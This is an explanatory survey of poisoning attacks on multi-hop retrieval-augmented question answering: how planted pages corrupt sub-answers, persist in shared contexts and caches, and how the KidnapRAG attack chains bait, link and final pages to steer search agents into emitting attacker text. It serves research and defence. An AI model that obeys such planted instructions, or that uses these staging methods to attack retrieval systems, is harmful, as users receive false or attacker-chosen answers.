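# Poisoned sub-answers in multi-step question answering with retrieval

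## How a question is split into steps, and where outside text enters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving passages from a collection of documents, the corpus. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a retriever, which searches the corpus, to a generator, which writes the answer with the retrieved passages in its input. Their corpus was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words. The retriever turned the question and every chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers) and returned the few chunks whose vectors best matched the question's.

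An operator can update the system by swapping documents, without retraining, because the facts are stored in the corpus as well as in the model. Lewis and colleagues rightly counted this as an advantage, but it also lets anyone else who can edit the documents change the system's answers.

One search is enough when a single passage contains the answer. A multi-hop question needs several facts, usually from different documents, and finding each fact is called a hop. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader must first find out that the singer is Thom Yorke, then look up his birthday. *HotpotQA* calls Thom Yorke a bridge entity, meaning the answer to one hop that the next hop needs by name.

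The original question never mentions the bridge entity, so a search on the question's own words tends to miss the page about it. In *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026), a single search gave the model (gpt-4o-mini) every passage it needed for 46% of two-hop questions, 7% of three-hop questions and 1% of four-hop questions. Methods that search step by step retrieved every needed passage for between 19% and 46% of the three-hop questions. Because of this gain, systems split a hard question into sub-questions and use each sub-answer to form the next sub-question, which means one corrupted sub-answer can send every later search to the wrong place.

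An invented example of a three-hop question is "Who designed the bridge over the river that runs through the town where the Tarnfell Museum stands?" The museum stands in Ostrey, the Leve runs through Ostrey, and Ada Morrow designed the bridge over the Leve. The bridge entities are Ostrey and the Leve, not the physical bridge.

Now suppose an attacker has planted a page that leads the system to place the museum in Kelby. The next sub-question is about the river through Kelby, which is the Sarn, and the last is about who designed the bridge over the Sarn. The system answers "Joss Pell". Only the first of the three sub-answers is false. Kelby does lie on the Sarn and Pell did design the bridge there, but these facts are about the wrong town. Because genuine documents support both later steps, the attacker only had to write about the museum.

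### Ways of splitting the question

Systems differ in when they choose their searches and in how much earlier text is still in the prompt when the model answers. Some use a shared context, where the model works through all the sub-questions in one growing prompt, so a passage retrieved for the first sub-question is still there at the third. Others use separate contexts, starting a fresh prompt for each sub-question and carrying over only something short, such as the sub-answer.

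**A full plan in advance.** *Reasoning in Trees* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has the model write out the sub-questions as a tree before it retrieves anything. Some sub-questions are parallel, so the system can answer them in any order; others are sequential, like all three in the Tarnfell case. The system drafts five candidate trees and keeps the most common shape. It searches for and answers each leaf separately, then the model builds each parent's answer from its children's answers. This is close to using separate contexts.

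A plan of this kind has blanks because the town or river is not yet known. An attacker who can only plant documents cannot influence the first draft of the plan but can influence what fills the blanks. Blanks also cause errors without an attacker. Kang and Li describe planning systems that guess a bridge entity wrongly or search with the placeholder still in the query.

In *GenDec*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to write sub-questions without blanks that earlier answers must fill. Their example is a question about how many tournaments the record holder of the Argentine PGA Championship has won. An ordinary decomposition has to find the record holder first and then insert the name into the second sub-question, and Wu and colleagues point out that a mistake in the first answer misguides the rest. GenDec instead retrieves paragraphs first and then writes complete sub-questions, the second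 of which names Roberto De Vicenzo. The second sub-question no longer has to wait for the first answer, but the name still comes from a retrieved paragraph. Outside text now enters at the planning stage, where a poisoned document (one that an attacker wrote or edited to change the system's answers) could shape the plan.

**One sub-question at a time.** In self-ask, a prompting method that Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes a follow-up question, gets an answer from a search engine, and then writes the next follow-up. Each question and answer stays in the same prompt, so later steps have the earlier ones as context.

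Kang and Li's own system has a similar control flow but passes less text between steps. One call to the model writes the next sub-question, a second answers it using only passages retrieved for that sub-question, and a short table stores the pair. The call that writes the next sub-question receives the original question and the table, but not the earlier passages. The steps therefore have nearly separate contexts, though a false entry in the table still reaches every later step.

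The same system can also cache sub-answers and reuse them for other people's questions. In a test of 1,000 questions with gpt-4o-mini, it answered 23.1% of sub-questions from the cache with no loss of accuracy. Kang and Li ran this test without an attacker. They set a strict threshold for reuse because a wrongly reused answer carries its error into another question. But the threshold is based on whether two sub-questions mean the same thing, so it would not catch a stored answer that was false from the start.

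**Retrieval interleaved with reasoning.** *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) introduces IRCoT, which has no explicit sub-questions. The system first retrieves paragraphs using the original question. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, and the system uses that sentence as the next search query and adds the new paragraphs to the prompt. The loop ends when a sentence contains "answer is" or after eight steps. A final model call answers the question from up to 15 collected paragraphs.

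All the steps share one context. The query is whatever the model last wrote, so if the model wrote that the Tarnfell Museum is in Kelby, that sentence would go to the retriever unchanged.

**Search agents.** *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the model more freedom. The model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. For question answering, the available actions are searching for a Wikipedia page, looking up a string on that page, and finishing with an answer. Every thought and observation stays in the prompt, so *ReAct* also uses a shared context.

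Such a loop is fragile even when no one has poisoned the text it retrieves. Yao and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers that PaLM-540B gave to HotpotQA questions. In 23% of them, the search had returned nothing useful, and they report that the model had trouble recovering.

ReAct is the ancestor of most of what now goes by the name agentic RAG, in which the model decides step by step what to search for and when to stop. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of these systems, write the loop down formally. At step $t$ the system has a working memory $M_t$, which starts out as the user's question. The model picks its next action from a distribution that depends on $M_t$. If the action is a search that returns text $o_t$, the memory becomes

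$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{o_t\}.$$

Once the system retrieves a poisoned passage, that passage is an input to every later decision unless something prunes the memory. Mishra and colleagues note that some systems do prune or summarise the memory, mainly to keep long prompts usable.

### What the attacker can do

In most of this research, the attacker can publish or edit documents but cannot change the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the user's question.

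*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists some ways an attacker can add text to the corpus. If the corpus comes from Wikipedia, the attacker can edit Wikipedia; the paper cites an earlier study's conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of its documents. If the corpus comes from the web, the attacker can post fake news or set up a website. A company's private corpus is harder to reach, but an insider can add text to it. The paper assumes that the attacker cannot read the corpus or query the model, and plants only a few texts for each target question. In one experiment, the attacker plants five for each question among about 2.7 million clean texts. In some experiments the attacker also knows the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator has downloaded a public retriever.

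According to Zou and colleagues, a planted text works only if the retriever returns it and the model then gives the attacker's answer because of it. They considered a single search. A multi-hop system searches again at every hop, which gives the attacker several chances to get a text retrieved, but each search has its own wording, which the attacker has to anticipate.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *KidnapRAG* that an attacker may not have to guess the sub-questions, because several commercial services show users their intermediate steps, search queries and sources. The attacker can put the target question to the system and read off the sub-questions. Choi and colleagues assume that a search engine will index the attacker's pages, but not that the attacker controls whether or when the system retrieves them. Hiding the intermediate queries would probably help only a little in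 a case like Tarnfell, where anyone can work out the first search from the question.

### Three kinds of planted text

Some planted text is an injected instruction, which is text in a retrieved document that the model obeys instead of reading as information. The idea goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), which named it indirect prompt injection. Earlier work on malicious prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, since both reach the model as text in the same prompt, and that a third party could exploit this by planting instructions where a search would find them. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and on test applications of their own. In the Tarnfell case, a page about the museum would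 contain an instruction about what to answer or search for next.

Other planted text makes a false claim without giving a command. For example, a page gives Kelby as the museum's town, and the model accepts it. Zou and colleagues, whose attack is of this type, see the lack of a command as an advantage for the attacker because earlier studies had found that detectors catch injected instructions with few misses and few false alarms. A detector that looks for commands would find none in such a page, but a second source on the museum's location might expose the false claim.

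The last kind is harder to identify because every sentence in it is true. A page might accurately report that the Tarnfell Museum lent its best-known painting to a gallery in Kelby, then discuss Kelby at length. Fact-checking each statement would reveal no errors, but a careless reader could still come away with the wrong town.

Kang and Li found a case of this happening with no planted text. They ran IRCoT with gpt-4o-mini on a question asking where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of the album *Darlings* formed his band. All three passages the model needed were in the prompt, and it had written that the band is based in Toronto. It then followed a passage about Greyhound buses in Philadelphia and answered with the Philadelphia terminal. This is only one example, but it shows that a true passage about the wrong city can mislead a model even after it has named the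 right one.

### Test sets and scores

Most experiments on multi-hop systems take their questions from three public test sets:

- HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, mostly two-hop, which crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia paragraphs.
- 2WikiMultihopQA, from Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, has 192,606 questions built from templates, each with the chain of facts that leads to its answer.
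- MuSiQue, from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, made by joining single-hop questions.

The choice of test set affects what an attack experiment can show. Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because models could often answer HotpotQA questions by a shortcut. In one of their examples, the reader must identify Kurt Vonnegut as the author of one book and then name the satirical novel he is best known for. Only one person in the supplied text is known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip the first step. Corrupting the first sub-answer may then do no damage, making the system look more robust than it is. To reduce such shortcuts in MuSiQue, they removed the earlier answer from each later sub-question and discarded the pairs that a trained model could still solve.

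What a model remembers from training also makes the results harder to interpret. In Kang and Li's tests, gpt-4o-mini without retrieval correctly answered 24% of MuSiQue questions, 41% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 53% of HotpotQA questions, as judged by another model. A planted document about a fact the model learned in training has to compete with that knowledge, which no model has about Tarnfell.

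Researchers mostly report two scores. One is exact match, the share of questions the system gets right. Shi and colleagues use a strict version, in which the answer must equal the reference answer, while Choi and colleagues use a looser one, in which the correct answer only has to appear somewhere in the response. LightRAG, one of the systems Kang and Li compare, tends to answer in full sentences with gpt-4o-mini. Its strict exact match was zero on all three test sets, although the judge accepted 70% of its HotpotQA answers.

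Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the attacker reaches a stated goal. Zou and colleagues define the goal as getting the system to give a particular wrong answer, chosen in advance. For Choi and colleagues, the attacker succeeds when the intended response appears in the output. In their main experiment, that response was harmful content, which they withheld.

The two scores don't have to add up to 100%. Under the loose definitions, "Joss Pell, though some sources name Ada Morrow" counts as both a correct answer and a successful attack. If the system accepts Kelby from the planted page at the first hop but then names a third designer, an attack aimed at "Joss Pell" has failed, even though the user still gets a wrong answer.

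## How a corrupted sub-answer reaches later steps

Suppose the planted page has led the system to record Kelby as the museum's town at the first hop. The mistake can then spread in four ways. The system may put "Kelby" into its next search. It may keep the planted page in the prompt for every later step. The page may change which sub-question the model generates next, or when the model stops searching. The system may also save the false answer and use it for someone else's question. Several of these can happen in the same run, and a defence that blocks one may not block the others.

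### The wrong name enters the next search

DeFT-RAG, the system that Kang and Li built, prompts the model to replace a description with a name in each new sub-question as soon as an earlier answer supplies one. "The town where the Tarnfell Museum stands" becomes "Kelby", and the next sub-question is "Which river runs through Kelby?" This query doesn't mention the museum, so a page that correctly places the museum in Ostrey is unlikely to rank high. The third sub-question, about the bridge over the Sarn, may not mention Kelby either.

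Kang and Li tested gpt-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA questions that compare two films through their directors. Sub-questions that still contained an unresolved description, such as "the director of" a film, got no answer 38% of the time, compared with 4% for sub-questions that asked for a single relation. Replacing the description with a name makes the search work, but if the name is wrong, it also removes the words that might have led back to the right entity.

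*THOR* (2026), a paper on multi-hop reasoning, describes the result as a chain "locally coherent but globally wrong". One warning sign it proposes is that individual hops score lower when checked as the chain goes on. Looking for this decline should catch a wrong entity that leads to poor evidence, but it would probably miss the error in the Tarnfell case, because genuine documents support both later steps.

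Ordinary mistakes are often caught before they do harm. In *Hi-Q* (2026), gpt-4o-mini split each of 1,000 MuSiQue questions in several ways, and voting over the final answers helped only a little. The paper's explanation is that bad splits rarely affect the final answer, because when the corpus cannot answer a sub-question, the system marks it as unresolved and refines it instead of inventing a value. A planted page removes this protection at the first hop by supplying an answer. If Kelby had no river, the protection could still work at the second hop, because that search would find nothing.

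The type of question also affects how far a wrong name can spread. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) separates comparison questions from those that need a bridge entity. "Which is older, the Tarnfell Museum or the Ostrey town hall?" names both buildings, so the system can write both sub-questions at the start. A false founding date for the museum could reverse the final answer, but it would not misdirect the search about the town hall. Averaging attack results over both types can therefore hide how far errors spread in bridge questions, where later searches depend on earlier answers.

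### The planted page stays in the prompt

When all the steps share one context, that context grows by a simple rule:

$$C_k = C_{k-1} \oplus \tau_k$$

Here $C_k$ is the context after step $k$, $\tau_k$ is the new record (what the model wrote, what it searched for and what came back), and $\oplus$ means that the system appends the record to the context. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the previous section's memory rule in this form for agents that use tools. A page that arrives at step 1 is therefore still in the prompt when the model writes its final answer.

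A shared context gives the attacker more than one chance. Suppose the first search returns the planted page and a genuine one, and the model correctly answers "Ostrey". If each later step starts with a fresh prompt that contains only that sub-answer, the planted page can no longer affect the answer. In a shared context, the page is still there when the model looks for the river, and a passage about Kelby could still lead the model to the Sarn. The model made the same kind of mistake without an attacker in the question about Greyhound buses, where it followed a passage about Philadelphia after it had already named Toronto.

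However, the genuine page also stays in the prompt, so a model that first answered "Kelby" can still notice at the third step that another source places the museum in Ostrey. A model that has received only the word "Kelby" has nothing to compare it with. Sharing the context therefore creates more chances both for the error to affect later steps and for the model to correct it. Which effect matters more in a given system has to be measured.

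An injected instruction in the shared context can target a later step without affecting the current one, which a false claim about the museum cannot do. The model would then answer the first sub-question correctly, with "Ostrey", and follow the instruction only when it wrote the final answer, so checking the first sub-answer would not reveal the problem.

### The page changes what the system does next

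In agentic RAG, each passage can also affect the next query and the decision to stop searching, as Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Backdoor in the Loop*. For example, a planted page about the Tarnfell Museum might dwell on a dispute over who founded it, and the model might then search for the founder instead of the town. The attack in *KidnapRAG* (Choi and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses documents that redirect the search a little at each step.

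Stopping too early is the simplest case to trace. Many systems use a judge, usually a language model, to decide after each search whether the evidence is sufficient. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) notes that a single false "yes" early on cancels every later step, including any that might have exposed the mistake.

DeFT-RAG makes two decisions of this sort, both with a small model of 4 billion parameters. For the first, before the system splits the question, the model reads the ten passages that best match it and estimates the probability that they contain everything needed. If the estimate is 0.7 or above, the system normally answers straight away. A planted page that mentioned the museum, the bridge and Joss Pell together might pass this test, and the system would then never look up the town or the river. This follows from the design, but Kang and Li did not try this attack.

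After each step, the small model also decides whether the sub-answers found so far are enough. It reads the original question and the table of sub-questions and answers, but not the passages behind them. Kang and Li included tables with a wrong answer in its training and labelled them as insufficient, which might help it catch errors about well-known facts. But for an obscure museum, it could detect that Kelby was wrong only from what it had learned in training.

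The check can also fail without an attacker. One test question asked when Barcelona signed the player to whom Messi's goals in the Copa del Rey had been compared. The system correctly identified Diego Maradona but then looked up his date of birth. The small model accepted the table as complete, and the system gave a wrong date.

Passages can also keep a search going for too long. Xu and colleagues studied an attacker who supplies a tampered retriever but leaves the documents and the search agent unchanged. Their results show how strongly the choice of passages can affect the length of a search, although they do not measure document poisoning. In the strongest setting, the agent searched 78% longer on HotpotQA and 88% longer on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Even with the additional searches, its answers got worse, and F1, a score for word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 24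 to 29 points.

In a related test, Xu and colleagues made the retriever return the same irrelevant page, about Pavia Cathedral, in nearly every search. The average number of searches per HotpotQA question rose from about 2.2 to just over 3, even though the researchers had not trained the retriever to prolong the search.

Sometimes the agent ends without committing to any answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, call this paralysis and count it separately from cases in which the agent adopts the planted claim. They inserted forged documents directly into the search results, so their figures don't account for the difficulty of getting such documents indexed. In the first round of their attack on HotpotQA, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 88% to 11%, but the attack success rate was only 24%, so most of the lost answers did not count as successful attacks.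 In the Tarnfell case, an agent that found one page for Ostrey and one for Kelby might report that the sources conflict. That is better than answering "Joss Pell", but an attacker who only wanted to keep the user from learning about Ada Morrow would still have succeeded.

### The system stores the false answer and reuses it

DeFT-RAG keeps the sub-questions and sub-answers from all questions in one cache. Before running a search for a new sub-question, it looks for a stored one with the same wording, ignoring capitals and punctuation. If it finds none, it takes the five most similar stored sub-questions, and the small model estimates the probability that one of them has the same meaning. If the probability is at least 0.8, the system reuses the stored answer without a search or a call to the main model. Otherwise it answers the sub-question as usual and caches the new pair.

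Suppose the question about the bridge has left "Kelby" in the cache as the museum's town. Another user then asks which railway station is nearest to the town where the Tarnfell Museum stands. The first sub-question is the same, so the system takes "Kelby" from the cache and searches for a station there. This second run never retrieves the planted page, so an investigator who looked through its retrieved documents would not find the source of the error. Deleting the page would not correct the cached answer, because the cache entry contains only a question and an answer, with no record of the page.

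Kang and Li conclude from their run of 1,000 questions that the system can safely reuse its answers. The cache saved 12.9% of the calls to the main model, and accuracy was 64.2% with it and 62.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is reasonable evidence that the cache seldom returns an answer that belongs to a different question, but Kang and Li did not test poisoning.

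In the closest test, Shah (2026, *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*) changed the numbers in source documents after a system using Qwen2.5-7B had cached answers from them. A cache that matched questions by similarity alone then gave wrong stored answers to 35% of HotpotQA queries. Shah added checks on whether the evidence had changed and whether the words of the stored answer appeared in freshly retrieved passages. These checks reduced the rate of wrong stored answers to zero, but they also reduced the share of queries answered from the cache from 62% to 0.5%.

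Shah's checks would probably catch "Kelby" once someone deleted the planted page. Until then, a new search could return the page again, and "Kelby" would appear in the new evidence too.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, study a different kind of cache-poisoning attacker, who sends the system a query written so that the cache stores a bad answer under a question that resembles other people's. A later user then receives the stored answer without any model rereading the evidence. Their defence looks for extra text in the stored query and blocks 82% to 98% of poisoned entries while rejecting 5% of legitimate ones. It would not help in the Tarnfell case, where an honest user asked an ordinary question and the false information came from a document.

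Agents with long-term memory can carry planted text between tasks in a similar way. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in one tool result and then gave the agent further tasks involving email, travel, banking and workplace chat. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna with one of five memory systems. Four of the five stored the instruction in some form in about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts facts from a session before saving them, stored it in 61%.

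The attack did not always succeed once the instruction was stored. Depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8% to 21% of later tasks, and in 9% to 46% after the researchers tuned the text to each system. In one run, the memory system Graphiti stored the whole instruction but left it out of the facts it returned for the next task. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the highest rate fell to 5.3% of later tasks, and one system's rate was zero. These tests measured how often agents carried out instructions, so they do not give a rate for false facts in a question-answering cache.

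### What separate contexts leave open

*GRASP* (Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu, 2026) gives each sub-question to its own sub-agent, a separate run of the model with a fresh prompt. The sub-agent receives the original question, its own sub-question, and the earlier sub-questions with their answers. The system discards the passages, searches and reasoning of previous sub-agents. In the Tarnfell case, it would have discarded the planted page before the search for the river began.

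Separate contexts do not keep a wrong name out of the next search. "Kelby" would still fill the blank in the next sub-question, and every later sub-agent would receive it in the list of earlier answers. The final answer also comes from that list. Separate contexts do not protect a cache either, since a cache stores the same short pairs that pass between the steps.

The page has less influence over the course of the search, but it still has some. GRASP plans all its sub-questions in advance, so a passage cannot add or remove one, but the passages a sub-agent reads can still affect whether it answers or searches again. DeFT-RAG chooses its sub-questions one at a time, and a false entry in the table can change which one comes next. It also uses the passages themselves in its early check on whether to answer directly, before there are any separate steps to protect.

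Whether an injected instruction survives depends on what the system passes on. Yang and colleagues sorted the planted text they found in agents' memories into exact copies, reworded versions that kept the meaning, and fragments. A free-text summary can carry any of these forward, and a later model may follow a reworded instruction just as it would the original, so summarising does not reliably remove instructions.

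If the step can pass on only a town's name, the instruction won't reach later steps, but its effect may. Suppose an instruction on the museum page caused the model to answer "Kelby". Later steps then receive the same word as they would from a page that made a false claim about the museum's location, so a detector that looks for commands in the sub-answer will find none.

### How the risk adds up

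A short calculation shows why researchers worry about long chains. Let $p_i$ be the probability that step $i$ goes wrong when every earlier step was right. The probability that at least one of $k$ steps goes wrong is

$$1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k).$$

If $p$ is 0.3 at each of three hops, the formula gives $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula and example for hops that offer the attacker independent opportunities.

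The formula counts a chain as corrupted even if a later step repairs it. To allow for repair, let $r$ be the probability that a step puts a wrong chain right again, and let $c_i$ be the probability that the chain is wrong after step $i$. Starting from $c_0=0$,

$$c_i=c_{i-1}(1-r)+(1-c_{i-1})p.$$

The first term covers chains that were already wrong and stay wrong, and the second covers chains that were right but go wrong at this step. With $p=0.3$ and $r=0.2$, the probability of a wrong chain is 30% after one hop, 45% after two and 52.5% after three. With more hops, this probability would level off at $p/(p+r)$, which is 60%.

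The values 0.3 and 0.2 are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The value of $r$ will probably be lower in a system that passes on only the word "Kelby" than in one that still has a genuine page about Ostrey in the prompt.

Both calculations also assume that the attacker has a new 30% chance at every hop, which isn't true if the attacker has planted only a single page about the museum. With separate contexts, that page is likely to turn up in the first search but not in a search about a river or a bridge. The risk is then 30% at the first hop and close to zero at later hops, for a total of about 30%. If later steps repair a fifth of the wrong chains each time, the total falls to 24% after the second hop and 19% after the third.

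In a shared context, the page is present at every step once retrieved, but the steps are still not independent because they all depend on whether the search returned it. Suppose the search returns the page half the time, and a page in the prompt has a 60% chance of misleading the model at each step. Each step taken alone again has a 30% risk. Without repair, the risk over three steps is $0.5\times(1-0.4^3)$, or about 47%, well below the 66% for independent steps.

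Even 47% may be too high for a single page. It was calculated as if a model that had resisted the page once were no more likely than before to resist it the next time. But the same model is reading the same text, and it may well react in the same way. If it always did, the risk over three steps would be back at 30%. The 66% figure applies if an attacker has planted a different page for each hop and success at each hop is independent of the others.

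## Injected instructions that take effect over several steps

The simplest injected instruction is a single command on one page to ignore the question and give the attacker's answer. A system that searches once and then answers has no later step in which to recover. A search agent writes a new thought after each search, and it often returns to the user's question there.

Choi and colleagues give an example from a ReAct agent running on Qwen2.5-32B. The user asked whether two plant names, Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya, both refer to orchids. The first search returned a page with a command to output the attacker's text. The model then wrote that it should focus on the original question, and it looked up Laeliocattleya, as it would have without the attack. When the planted page instead made a false claim about Broughtonia, the model wrote that the information conflicted and made the same search.

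How often a single command fails depends on the model and the wording. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini resisted between 21% and 72% of the commands it had read, depending on the framing. Claude Haiku resisted all 11 it read. These are small samples, with 20 runs per condition. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web over many rounds and then write a report with citations. In an experiment of 3,520 sandboxed runs, they found ordinary injected instructions nearly ineffective.

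### How KidnapRAG works

KidnapRAG, an attack that Choi and colleagues published in July 2026, first changes what the agent is looking for and later supplies the attacker's content. The attacker starts from whatever intermediate steps and search queries the system shows its users, and cannot see the model, the system prompt, the retriever or any private reasoning.

The attacker then publishes pages with three different roles:

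- A bait page matches one of the observed search queries and gives the agent an apparent reason to search for something else.
- A link page turns up in that new search. It presents the detour as progress and points to a further search. The chains in the experiments had between zero and four links.
- A final page contains the attacker's content and an instruction to return it as the answer.

The attacker needs new bait for each question but can reuse the link and final pages. The detour leads to an invented subject that no genuine page covers, so only the bait has to compete with real pages in the search results.

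In the Tarnfell case, the bait would be a page about the museum that sends the agent to look up an unrelated subject before settling on a town. A few searches later, most of the recent text in the prompt, including the agent's own thoughts, is about that subject. The final page then looks like the end of a search already under way, and the attacker never has to claim that the museum is in Kelby.

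The bait contains an instruction to stop the current task, and one of the link pages contains an instruction to discard the user's question. But the next action requested on each of these pages is another search, which the agent does all the time. A single command instead requests the attacker's answer immediately, while the user's question is still the main thing in the prompt. Choi and colleagues tracked the chain's effect by having the model score two possible next actions after each step, one that served the attacker and one that gave the correct answer. After the agent read the bait, the correct action's score fell or failed to recover, and the attacker's action's score stayed high along the chain.

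### How often the attack succeeded

Choi and colleagues tested two kinds of search agent, ReAct and WebThinker. ReAct ran on Qwen2.5-32B or Llama-3.3-70B. WebThinker, which lets a reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers) search while it reasons, ran on QwQ-32B or a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers randomly sampled 100 questions from each of three datasets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA.

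The researchers compared KidnapRAG with seven other attacks. Five of these plant a command, in some cases with text meant to make the model accept it, and two, including PoisonedRAG, rely on misleading content. The researchers gave every attack five planted documents for each search query the agent had made in a clean run, and used the same method to get them all retrieved. Differences in the results should therefore come mainly from how the documents affected the agent after it had read them.

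Success means that the attacker's harmful text appeared in the output, and exact match means that the correct answer did. The results on HotpotQA were:

| Agent and model | Exact match, no attack | Exact match, KidnapRAG | Success, KidnapRAG | Success, best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 20% | 39% | 35% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 71% | 35% | 51% | 4% |
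| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 68% | 46% | 23% | 9% |

The attack succeeded more often on MuSiQue, in 53% to 78% of cases. With Llama-3.3-70B, exact match there fell from 38% to 1%. Even without an attack, the agents did much worse on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA. The MuSiQue corpus had about 48,000 documents, compared with 5.2 million for HotpotQA. Either difference might have helped the attacker, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

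KidnapRAG's chain of instructions made the most difference with models that resisted single commands. Qwen2.5-32B often followed them. A one-step attack that pretends the task is already complete succeeded against it on 35% of questions in HotpotQA, 61% in MuSiQue and 53% in 2WikiMultihopQA. KidnapRAG succeeded on 39%, 66% and 54%, and none of the differences is statistically significant. KidnapRAG's lead was significant in the other nine combinations of model and test set.

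The KidnapRAG figures also somewhat overstate the attack's success, because for each model and test set they use the chain length that worked best on those same questions. On HotpotQA, success with QwQ-32B ranged from 19% with no links to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four. With Llama-3.3-70B, it ranged from 46% to 64%. An attacker who had to choose the length in advance would probably do a little worse.

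Another limit is that the attacker's text was unrelated to the question. Choi and colleagues found broadly similar results when they used a short database command as the target, but a user who asked about orchids would notice either text. The success rates therefore don't show how often this kind of chain could produce a believable wrong answer such as "Joss Pell". The fall in exact match is more informative about ordinary use because it counts every question on which the user no longer gets the right answer. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

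### What each part of the chain contributes

To test whether the chain itself mattered, Choi and colleagues merged the three kinds of page into one document with the same content. Success fell from 39% to 12% with Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, from 64% to 19% with Llama-3.3-70B, and from 51% to 6% with QwQ-32B. This is the best evidence that the order in which the agent reads the text matters as well as the text itself.

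They also removed one kind of page at a time. The attack's success rate with Qwen2.5-32B fell to 21% without the bait and to 28% without the links. But the links were not always necessary. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the same model gave the attacker's text for 54% of questions both with four links and with none.

Removing the final page cut attack success to zero, but the ReAct agents still lost most of their accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B's exact match on HotpotQA fell from 75% to 18%, slightly lower than under the full attack, because the detour was enough to keep the agent from answering the question. WebThinker lost much less accuracy, with exact match falling from 71% to 61% when it used QwQ-32B.

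Limiting the number of searches could block the longer chains. A chain with four links needs at least six searches, while the test questions need two to four. With a limit of three, the best result for a chain short enough to fit is 26% with QwQ-32B, down from 51%, and 51% with Llama-3.3-70B, down from 64%. This effect is inferred from the results for different chain lengths, and the defence has not been tested. The limit would also stop the agent from answering many four-hop questions.

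Hiding an agent's reasoning and search queries gives some protection, but attackers who have to guess the queries can still succeed often. Choi and colleagues tested this with WebThinker. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate fell from 51% to 38% with QwQ-32B but stayed at 23% with DeepSeek-R1-32B. On MuSiQue, it fell from 57% to 30% with QwQ-32B and from 53% to 33% with DeepSeek-R1-32B.

A defender might instead look for runs that differ from normal ones. In the experiments, the distance between an attacked run and a clean run on the same question correlated moderately with the attack's success for ReAct (0.52) but only weakly for WebThinker (0.10). A score for how far the reasoning had moved towards the attacker's answer did better, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.68. That score is useful for research but not for defence, because computing it requires both the correct answer and the attacker's.

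### Defences applied at every step

Choi and colleagues also ran the attacks against three existing defences, which they applied each time the agent retrieved text.

The sandwich defence repeats the task after the untrusted text, so that the model reads this reminder last. Schulhoff illustrates it with a translation task in *Sandwich Defense*. In a search agent, the reminder follows the retrieved passages.

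Spotlighting changes untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three methods: putting markers at the start and end of the text, inserting a special character between all its words, or encoding the whole text. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Inserting the special character reduced attack success on a summarising task with GPT-3.5-Turbo from about 50% to 3%. The test documents all contained variations of one simple command, and the model read each document in a single step.

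Google researchers later reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that Spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads) in the injected command. If so, a good result with Spotlighting doesn't show that the model has learned to treat marked text as information only.

RAGDefender removes passages that look too much like one another, on the theory that planted passages all push the same claim. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, designed it to work without any extra calls to a language model. For multi-hop questions, it computes each passage's mean similarity $a_i$ and median similarity $m_i$ to the other retrieved passages. It then estimates the number of planted passages as

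$$N = \#\{\, i : a_i > \operatorname{mean}(a) \ \text{and}\ m_i > \operatorname{median}(m) \,\}$$

and removes the $N$ passages that feature most strongly in the most similar pairs.

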